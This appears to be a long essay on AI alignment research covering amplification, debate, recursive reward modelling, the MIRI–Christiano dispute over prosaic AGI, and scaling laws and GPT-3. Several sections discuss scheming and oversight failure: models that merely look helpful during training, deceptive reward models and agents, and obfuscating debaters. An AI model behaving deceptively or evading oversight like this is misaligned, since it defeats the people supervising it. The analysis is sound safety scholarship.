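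Nobody tells the model the right answer to a long question. If the method works, the model's answers approximate what a huge team of copies of the expert would produce, though the model may reach them in a completely different way. For a question that involves values, such as which of two public transport systems a city should build, the model would also have to learn from the expert how to weigh cost against convenience.

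Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break questions down, depending on the task. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This is a good result for competitiveness, at least on tasks where breaking down a question is much easier than answering it.

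The "expert" in all five tasks was a short program. As the researchers pointed out, the experiments therefore give no evidence about whether people can break down the questions they would most want to ask an AGI. They argued that people can, because the breakdown only has to help a little. If ten copies of a model working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. The nonprofit Ought studied how people can split a hard task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time, under the name factored cognition.

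Another worry is that errors could build up from round to round. In the worked example, each long answer depends on two shorter ones. If the two-step answers were right 99 per cent of the time, errors were independent and training never corrected them, the answers in the fifth round would be right only about 85 per cent of the time. The real experiments avoided such a collapse, but they used tasks with clear answers and a program that never made a mistake. Yudkowsky, among others, doubted that a system built from imperfect imitations would stay aligned.

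Amplification depends more on the prosaic AGI assumption than learning from comparisons does. It needs a learner that people can copy freely and train on question-and-answer pairs. The learner must also improve gradually, because each version supervises the next. If AGI came from an algorithm that went from useless to superhuman in one jump, there would be no trustworthy intermediate versions to help supervise it. But the idea of breaking a hard question into pieces that people can check would apply to any AI that answers questions.

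Judging from public accounts, the full procedure is still a research proposal. But its broader idea, that AI should help people supervise AI, survives in what Google DeepMind now calls amplified oversight.

### Debate

Amplification depends on a person asking the right subquestions, while debate gives that job to an AI with a reason to find flaws. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. In their game, two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One network can play both sides and learn by RL from its wins and losses. After training, users can take the network's opening answer without running a debate.

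Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If both agents play well, each picks the objection most likely to defeat the other, so the judge can treat one short line of argument as evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments without hearing them all. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

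"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Alice's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. Without debate, a judge who can only check solutions quickly can supervise problems in a class called NP. With perfectly played debates, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. But the proof assumes debaters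 with unlimited computing power and questions with exact answers.

The experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while both debaters saw all of it. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

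Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without this rule, the honest player won 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. This fits the theory, because a liar who can't change their answer is easier to catch.

The experiment was very different from a debate between superhuman AIs. Untrained debaters chose pixels by searching through possible moves, with full access to the judge. Nobody argued in words, and no human acted as judge. Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which people argued about whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they played the game only informally. In both games, the debaters knew more than the judge, as a substitute for reasoning better. This is reasonable, but a judge who can't see a picture may still understand every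 statement about it, and might not understand every statement in an argument about advanced physics.

Irving and colleagues listed many ways that debate could fail. Judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. A good answer might depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence, when a debate tends to focus on one. Debate could also require too large a network, because arguing for an answer may take more capacity than producing it. Irving and colleagues hoped that practice at finding counterarguments would improve the network's reasoning, and suggested that an answer nobody can explain might not be worth the danger.

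The prosaic part of debate is its training method, self-play, which had already produced superhuman Go programs. Using one network for both sides keeps the debaters equally strong, which the method needs because a much stronger liar might win. The rules work with any kind of debater, including people, and the theorems don't involve neural networks.

Perhaps for this reason, theorists have continued to work on debate. In the original theory, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which the honest side has the advantage even when its computing time is limited. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a version meant to prevent obfuscation, where a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that the honest one can't find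 the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this line of theory. This theoretical work leaves open whether human judges are good enough, and unlike learning from comparisons, debate has not become a standard way to train language models.

### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling extends learning from comparisons to tasks that people can't evaluate alone. Leike and colleagues first train an agent on a simple task, using a reward model that learns from a user's feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps evaluate a third, and so on. Each new agent is more capable than the last and is trained with a new reward model.

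Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book, and the user can train an agent to do it in the same way. They regard the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. This difference matters for competitiveness because RL can find solutions no human would have suggested, and the user only has to recognise that they are good.

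The plan assumes that a model can learn what the user intends accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a hard yes-or-no question, since checking the answer can be as difficult as finding it. Leike and colleagues answer that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

Dividing up the evaluation risks leaving something out. If the assistants check the novel's plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks whether it copies another book, the agent may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose a list of things to check and another to point out what is missing. They left open whether one agent's mistakes would grow as it helped to train the next. They argued that if the mistakes could be kept small, one could reason step by step, as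 in a proof by induction, to show that the whole series of agents was aligned.

Recursive reward modeling was the least tested of the four designs in 2018. Leike and colleagues cited successes with learned rewards in Atari games, simple grid worlds and simulated robots, but these tested only the first step of the method, without the recursion. They described the proposal as a research direction rather than a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

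They described the method in terms of deep RL because that was the leading way to train capable agents, though they thought most of their approach would work with other scalable learners. The recursion, however, needs agents that improve in manageable steps and can do useful work as assistants. Using AI to help people evaluate something difficult requires much less, and would make sense even if the system under evaluation were built without machine learning.

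That more general part is now ordinary practice, as developers often use one language model to help judge another. The proposal for a long series of agents, each helping people supervise a more capable successor, is much more ambitious, and it is the part that would matter for superhuman AI. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, still listed two basic difficulties: getting feedback good enough to keep the reward model accurate, and detecting deceptive behaviour in both the reward model and the agent.

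### What a black-box method cannot see

All four methods determine what a learner trains on and evaluate it by its behavior. Two systems could behave identically during training, one because it wants to help and the other because it wants to look helpful, and these methods would reward them equally. Christiano described to Filan an extreme case in which a system works well except that it starts trying to kill everyone in one out of every quadrillion decisions. Ordinary training would almost certainly never include such a decision.

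Researchers often use "outer alignment" to mean choosing a good objective and "inner alignment" to mean getting a system to adopt it. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), much of the literature on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. Seven of the eleven proposals it compares therefore combine one of these methods with a separate technique for making the system robust. In some, a human examines the system as it changes during training, with help from the current model. Others use tools for inspecting the inside of the network. Such tools may catch things that behaviour doesn't reveal, but they lack some of the generality that made black-box methods attractive. A tool for reading one kind of network might be useless on another, while a human can judge a debate without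 knowing what kind of network produced the arguments.

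## The objection that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned

A person can reject the prosaic AGI assumption because they doubt that known techniques will ever produce AGI, or because they expect the techniques to work but doubt that anyone could make the resulting system safe. People at MIRI have mostly argued that such a system can't be made safe, and were doing so years before Christiano's essay.

Steady progress in language models is evidence against the prediction that the techniques behind them would stall, but it doesn't count against the view of people at MIRI, who fear that the techniques will succeed. Evidence that very capable models are easy to align would count against MIRI's view.

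### A fast route to an unsafe machine

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, discussed its strategy with three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He contrasted this with autopilot software, whose designers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about its behaviour.

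Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching a project on the verge of AGI with results that would make its system safe. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a friendly AI, and he thought it too optimistic to count on one. Three years later, Christiano argued that researchers should look for roughly that technique.

Yudkowsky didn't object to neural networks as such. When Amodei asked about a vision system that learned statistically, Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put it inside a friendly AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system made no decisions about what to do. He was more nervous about systems that find policies by trial and error, especially if those policies included changing the system itself. He thought the learning algorithms of 2013 were basically fine at the level of power they had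 then, but he would worry much more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

His main reason was that testing can't reproduce the situation of a superintelligent system at large in the world. After a thousand good draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but he considered this situation a draw from a different one. Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it.

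In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger accept that MIRI's staff were slow to see how far deep learning might go. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, recalls that in January 2015 he gave deep learning a 10 to 40 per cent chance of reaching AGI. He also says that Yudkowsky's best guess in 2003 was a small, clean, well-understood program that would take over improving itself. A commenter added that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had intended to build such a program. Soares and Yudkowsky became more confident in deep learning around 2016, after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and by 2022 Soares thought something like it was fairly likely to produce the first AGI.

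His 2015 estimate is very close to the one Christiano gave in 2016, so the two sides hardly disagreed about whether prosaic AGI might happen, only about whether anyone could do anything useful with it. In a late 2021 discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky said that the danger comes from the powerful work a system does, whether gradient descent or some other method produced the system. If he is right, MIRI's mistaken forecast about neural networks counts against its record but does little to weaken its argument.

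### Messy AI and principled AI

In early 2017, Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda on machine learning, described the dispute as a choice between aligning "messy" AI, such as a system found by gradient descent, and developing "principled" AI, whose design follows from a theory of good reasoning. Both sides agreed that a mind picked at random would have values far from human ones, and that a highly capable agent would by default gather resources and deceive its operators. They also agreed that the highest score on a simple objective usually comes from something bizarre, and that patching each failure doesn't fix the underlying problem.

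According to Taylor, MIRI's case for principled AI is that people would have a reason to trust it. Her example is minimax, the standard algorithm for games such as chess. It considers each possible move, assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off. A person can follow this reasoning and explain why the program made a given move. MIRI hoped to understand intelligence in general that well. A neural network that learns to guess which mathematical claims are true may be useful, but its builders still won't know what makes a guess reasonable, and they have no comparable explanation of why it should be trusted.

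Christiano started from the competition between AI developers. He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to find a better route to AGI than everyone else, so they should take whatever approach works and try to make it serve human purposes. He also suspected that good reasoning is messy in the way biology is, in which case there may be no tidy theory of it to find.

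In the discussion of Taylor's account, Christiano told Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, that he wanted a recipe for turning the products of each promising line of AI research into a competitive AI that isn't working against its users. Wei Dai pointed out that recipes for two lines of research wouldn't guarantee a recipe for a system that combines them. Christiano hoped to solve each one and then their combinations, starting with those that developers seemed most likely to use.

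Taylor saw a similar weakness in Christiano's approach, which had to work on any AI people might build, whereas MIRI needed only one good design. She was still somewhat optimistic about his approach and pessimistic about the alternatives, partly because she expected that if it failed, researchers would find a clear obstacle and learn which easier version of the problem to try.

### Imperfect copies of a good person

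In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of the model. Christiano replied passage by passage. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the scheme. His general complaint was that whenever Christiano resolved one difficulty, the answer seemed to make another worse.

Yudkowsky did like the idea of imitation. He illustrated the problem with ordinary training using an AI that writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a decent person would avoid this problem because it would do only what the person would have done.

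An exact imitation is unlikely, though, so the kind of error that remains matters a lot. A copy that behaves just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would probably be fine, but one that merely passes for human in conversation might have any flaw that a human judge can't detect. Yudkowsky thought that an imitation good enough to stay smart and decent, even as a small part of an enormous bureaucracy, was "a pretty huge ask".

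Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter AI, produced by amplification, to oversee each learner with some access to the learner's internal workings. He also wanted other techniques for finding situations in which the learner might behave terribly. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

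This is a fair reply, but it gives up the property Yudkowsky found most attractive, which was that the scheme would be safe because it copied a safe person. The scheme would now be safe only if the overseer could catch what was wrong with the copy, using tools that nobody had in 2018.

### Many limited minds

Amplification also has to combine many limited copies into something much cleverer than any of them. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, decent people who each carry out one step of a huge computation can't steer it if none of them understands what it is doing.

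Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced way of training neural networks that has no simple everyday metaphor. He suspected that they could do it only by blindly running some other intelligent program, and that the workers' good intentions would not affect that program's goals.

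Christiano thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and said his argument didn't assume that good parts make a good whole. He planned to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that added capability without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that if the agents did set up a harmful optimiser, he would be "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. The experiments he published later that year couldn't settle it, because they used a short program in place of a person.

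Yudkowsky also doubted that the process would keep pursuing the right goal over many rounds. AlphaGo had improved through a similar loop, in which a network learned to predict the results of a search and then guided a better search. But Go has an exact definition of winning, which kept the program working toward the right goal. An amplified person has no outside score to check against, only the opinions that further thought produces. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each one had only a short time to think.

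### The danger of a strong imitator

Imitating someone can take more ability than outperforming them. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. An AI that could imitate a person in every respect might therefore have to be smarter than anyone alive, and someone would have to build it before amplification had made any AI safe. A weaker AI would be less dangerous, but its imitations might not be intelligent or decent enough to be useful.

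Christiano had once suggested training a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and testing them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how much testing this would take. To corrupt a billion of the quadrillion messages that pass through the system, a dishonest predictor has to shift only about a millionth of its probability away from the honest predictions, so each comparison with a real person is very slight evidence against it. A million comparisons reduce its odds by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. He doubled the seven million to 14 million because some dishonest predictors would get lucky. Since each comparison requires a person to think for a day, that comes to about 38,000 years of thought, and he suspected that the system might need this much for every dishonest predictor.

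Christiano's best guess was that better mathematics could reduce the extra work to a fixed number of comparisons per dishonest predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about using large numbers of predictors, and he agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable. He thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless. He now preferred to verify the learner's behaviour and inspect its internal workings. If this could rule out harmful optimisation, a poor imitation would be incompetent rather than dangerous, and amplification would have to make up for its mistakes.

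Researchers still disagree about how dangerous a strong imitator would be. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including two from Yudkowsky and one from Christiano himself. They explain why they think all six fail, starting from the fact that training pushes such a learner to be indistinguishable from a human, which would make it safe. This is a good reason to expect imitation to be safer than most kinds of training. It is less reassuring about current language models, because developers usually follow imitation with RL, which rewards the models for results.

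Yudkowsky concluded that amplification was not a way to get an aligned AGI unless you already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because he thought people rarely had ideas that squarely addressed any part of the problem. Christiano thought that the difficulties were real but that most of them would affect MIRI's research too, and that working on topics such as decision theory looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought agent foundations might avoid these difficulties mainly if someone planned to build AGI without large-scale machine learning, which he considered a very serious handicap.

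### Evolution and the toolbox of 2018

Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented that he thought the two sides differed mainly over how hard it would be to solve the central difficulties with the machine-learning toolbox of 2018, and that this last disagreement was less important. As he understood it, Soares expected an aligned AGI, if people ever built one, would probably combine ordinary narrow machine learning with parts that looked nothing like contemporary machine learning.

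Bensinger traced the pessimism about the toolbox to an analogy that Yudkowsky had explained to the podcast host Sam Harris. Natural selection optimised humans only to spread their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of doing that. Yudkowsky expected the same from gradient descent. If developers optimise a network so hard for some task that it becomes generally intelligent, the network won't have that task as its goal.

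Christiano thought the analogy shows that there is a problem but gives little evidence of how hard it is, since evolution made no attempt to avoid it. Developers can train a system on cases where the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. They can try to find out what it is thinking, and they can use an AI that is nearly as smart to guide its training. He also thought developers were aiming for a system that accepts correction, which is easier than instilling a precise goal and more like breeding an animal for docility. He saw a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans using quite basic methods.

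Much of this depends on whether AI improves gradually, because otherwise no overseer will be nearly as smart as the AI it oversees. Commenting on Soares's 2022 post, Christiano said that Soares's dismissal of prosaic alignment seemed strange if he gave a 50 per cent chance to ordinary gradient descent driving the crucial improvements. Soares replied that he didn't hold that view. He expected thresholds like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, after which some process other than the original training drives much of the improvement. A method that works below such a threshold might fail above it, and no experiment below it could rule this out. Christiano saw little sign of thresholds in machine learning so far. AI that writes code was improving at about the same rate as AI for other tasks, and he expected it to speed up AI research gradually.

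Neither had persuaded the other, and the arguments hadn't become much more precise. AI Impacts had already called Christiano's many disagreements with MIRI "messy" in its 2019 summary of his views.

### Language models and the doubt about imitation

In another comment on the 2022 post, Christiano returned to Yudkowsky's remark that decent imitation was a huge ask. He thought progress in language modelling had made this view look much worse than it did in 2018. He thought developers were likely to get inexact imitations of people that did useful work and broadly agreed with human common sense about what one ought to do. He found it quite plausible that this would happen well before any AI was powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end. He was less sure that the imitations would stay decent when many worked together, and he didn't consider the matter settled.

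Christiano also brought up an older example of Yudkowsky's, in which a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might not know that the music was worth mentioning. Christiano thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already understood enough about what people care about to point out such a consequence, and Soares agreed.

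But Soares said the doubt about imitation didn't look much weaker to him yet. The good behaviour of an AI too weak to be dangerous is little evidence about how a more capable successor will behave, just as chimpanzees can have many offspring without their intelligent descendants wanting to spread their genes as widely as possible. He also still doubted that people could divide the hardest kinds of thinking among many harmless reasoners without making the whole group dangerous, and he saw little evidence either way.

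Christiano argued that if MIRI predicts that powerful AIs will make plans they can't explain, then existing AIs that *can* explain their plans must be some evidence against MIRI's view. Soares accepted that he was losing a little credit each day to Christiano's more specific predictions, but he didn't think it was much. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Soares's view gave an 80 per cent chance to the harmless, helpful models of 2022 and Christiano's gave 95 per cent. Observing such models would then multiply the odds in favour of Christiano's view by only about 1.2.

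Christiano has the stronger argument about what Yudkowsky wrote in 2018, since useful and mostly decent imitation turned out to be much easier than that passage suggested. This doesn't refute MIRI's broader view, which is about systems that don't exist yet. But a view with so few consequences before the dangerous stage is also hard to support, and Christiano complained that nothing seemed to count against it "until the end of days". Soares did say he would be surprised if coding tools improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter on their own. Coding tools have come much closer to that ability since 2022. If they reach it smoothly, that will be evidence against his expectation of thresholds, but only indirect evidence that such systems can be aligned.

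### From new foundations to a call for a halt

If existing techniques can't produce an aligned AGI, one response is to look for others. In 2017 MIRI began a research programme on new foundations for AI, which it hoped would be easier to understand and align than the products of gradient descent. It kept most of this work private by default, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. At the end of 2020, it reported that the programme had stalled. A MIRI employee later wrote that an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though it had led to essentially nothing.

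The failure bears out Christiano's warning about the handicap of doing without large-scale machine learning, but it provides very little evidence about whether his own approach would work. Because MIRI published so little, outsiders also have difficulty telling whether the ideas were wrong or a small group couldn't develop them in time.

MIRI then had no technical approach it expected to work, and it began trying to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. By early 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication over research. An outsider's post, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, describes MIRI's aim as stopping AGI research entirely, and says that its leaders expect this to fail but see no better option. The post also describes it as troubling that Christiano and Rohin Shah, who have thought about the same arguments for years, consider catastrophe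 much less likely than MIRI's leaders do.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for the general public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour in training. They think such an AI would most want a world containing almost nothing that humans value, and that a superintelligent one could create it. This is the 2018 objection with the evolution analogy at its centre, now applied to every company building frontier AI rather than to one of Christiano's proposals.

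Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that MIRI's story had hardly changed since 2008, although the systems had changed completely. Like Forethought, she thought training on human text might make current AI safer than the book suggests. A MIRI employee responded that the choice between deep learning and older methods had never been central to Yudkowsky's argument. On that argument, alignment would be hard even if a machine's makers understood every part, and deep learning makes it harder because developers grow their systems instead of designing them. This fits what Yudkowsky said in 2013, so it answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well. It answers the point about human text less well, because training data could have pushed a network a long way towards human values even if its developers don't understand it. Another critic repeated Christiano's argument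 about breeding for docility and found no reply to it in the book's supplementary material.

At the start of 2026, MIRI was calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. One of its employees told potential donors that the organisation's recent output consisted of the book and the work of a technical governance team, and that it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before.

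## Scaling laws, GPT-3 and the change in researchers' expectations

Christiano's main evidence in 2016 that AGI might be prosaic was that learning algorithms had done well for thirty years. OpenAI published more specific evidence in 2020. In January, its researchers reported that a language model's error falls along a predictable curve as the model grows. In May, they reported that GPT-3, about a hundred times the size of its predecessor GPT-2, could do many tasks that nobody had trained it to do. These results made it easier to believe that known techniques would produce much more capable systems.

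### How researchers measure a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computation. To find one, researchers train many models that differ in one of these respects and measure each model's error, or loss, on text it didn't train on. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters (weights) and as many as 1.5 billion. They used the text of about 20 million web pages linked on Reddit, which came to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

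For models that have plenty of data and train until they stop improving, they found

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only translate tokens into numbers the network can use. *N*c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, which depends on how the text is divided into tokens and has no deeper meaning. If you plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the size, the models fall on a straight line with a slope of −0.076.

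A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the predicted loss by 16 per cent (a factor of 10^−0.076, or 0.84). Going from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, is a 117-fold increase and cuts the predicted loss by 30 per cent, from about 2.30 to 1.60. The typical probability the model gives to the actual next token therefore rises from one in ten to one in five. This is a best case, because GPT-3's training ended while the model was still improving. The improvement is dependable, but halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

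Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. The network's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent, which suggested that progress didn't depend on finding a clever arrangement of layers. Design still mattered somewhat, because the LSTM, an older kind of network, did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones.

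"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offers no solid theory of why its laws hold, and it acknowledges that this makes it hard to know when to trust them. It also points out that two of the laws contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, because the law for computation predicts a lower loss there than the law for data allows. At least one of the two laws must therefore fail by that point.

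### The correction of 2022

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the model's size means halving the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra computation should go into size. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. They had found it more efficient to train a very large model and stop before it finished improving. The recommendation looks odd at first, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size, but both exponents describe models that have finished improving.

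Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models. They estimated the best split of computation between model size and training data in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow about equally. With ten times the computation, the model and the dataset should each be roughly three times as large.

They traced the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and is usually lowered over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated losses from partway through a run as the results of training on less data. Those losses are worse than the final loss of a shorter run whose learning rate has already come down, so small amounts of data looked less useful than they were, which distorted the comparison between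 size and data. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their claim with a new model, Chinchilla. It used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 trained on fewer than two.

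One of their three methods fits the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third is the cost of finite training. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Scaling can shrink only the other two terms, so the 16 per cent cuts can't go on for ever. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and questioned the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported for this fit, though the advice to grow size and data together survived.

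The correction was good news for anyone who expected AGI to come from scale, since it produced better models with the same amount of computation. But it also showed the risk of extrapolating. The 2020 laws fitted the experimental results very well, yet developers who followed them spent two years training models that were too big for the amount of training data they used. If training data has to grow as fast as model size, the supply of good text also becomes a limit sooner.

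### What GPT-3 could and couldn't do

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a language model's abilities improve with size, as its loss does. They trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which they named GPT-3. All eight had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. The researchers adjusted some settings, such as the learning rate, to suit each size, but the main difference between the models was the number of parameters, and with it the amount of computation.

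The usual way to make a language model do a task was to train it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which meant putting a few examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text the model was asked to continue, without changing its weights. For instance, the model might see several English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence to translate. Brown and colleagues also tried giving one example, or only an instruction.

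The loss continued to follow the earlier trend with little or no deviation over another two orders of magnitude of computation, but results on individual tasks were less uniform.

| Task | GPT-3's few-shot result | Pattern across model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 71.2% | Smooth improvement |
| Last word of a passage | 86.4% | Strong improvement |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | The 13-billion model was right about half the time |
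| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | The 13-billion model was right less than 10% of the time |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (a deliberately hard set) | Almost halfway from guessing to the best specialised system | Every smaller model was guessing |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | GPT-3 did no better than guessing |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | No model could do it |

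Translation also improved smoothly, and GPT-3 outscored systems trained to answer trivia questions. Its reading comprehension results ranged from nearly human to worse than those of much older systems.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. For the other tests, a bug in the filter left some questions in the training text. Retraining would have been too expensive, so they estimated the effect afterwards and marked the results they doubted.

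The last-word task is the most relevant to what people expected of scale. Other researchers had recently pointed out that doubling a model's size had improved the best score by only 1.5 per cent, and argued that adding more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the previous best by 8 percentage points with no examples, and by 18 with a few. Giving the smallest model examples lowered its score by almost 20 per cent, so anyone who had tested the method only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

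### Why a loss curve doesn't predict abilities

Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They wrote that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared it to economic growth, which can be steady even though no one can predict from it which technologies are coming.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most text has nothing to do with any one ability. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives those answers rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The model has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model with different random starting weights can differ in loss by about 0.02, so the change would be too small to detect.

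The way a task is scored can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Brown and colleagues counted a sum as right only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right 6 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 66 per cent of the time. This may explain some of the jump in arithmetic, but the improvement is still sudden for someone who wants to use the model for sums.

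A forecaster in early 2020 could therefore have predicted GPT-3's loss quite well without knowing that it would add three-digit numbers but fail to reverse a word. This matters more for alignment than for most engineering, because an ability such as deceiving people might also appear without any visible change in the loss curve.

### From a curve to an argument about AGI

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, had already given a general reason to rely on scale. He reviewed computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers had tried to build in human knowledge of the subject, but general methods based on search and learning eventually did better because they could use more computation. Christiano had made a similar observation in 2016. But Sutton's lesson is about what kind of method works best, so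 it is compatible with the view that nobody has yet found the learning method that will produce AGI.

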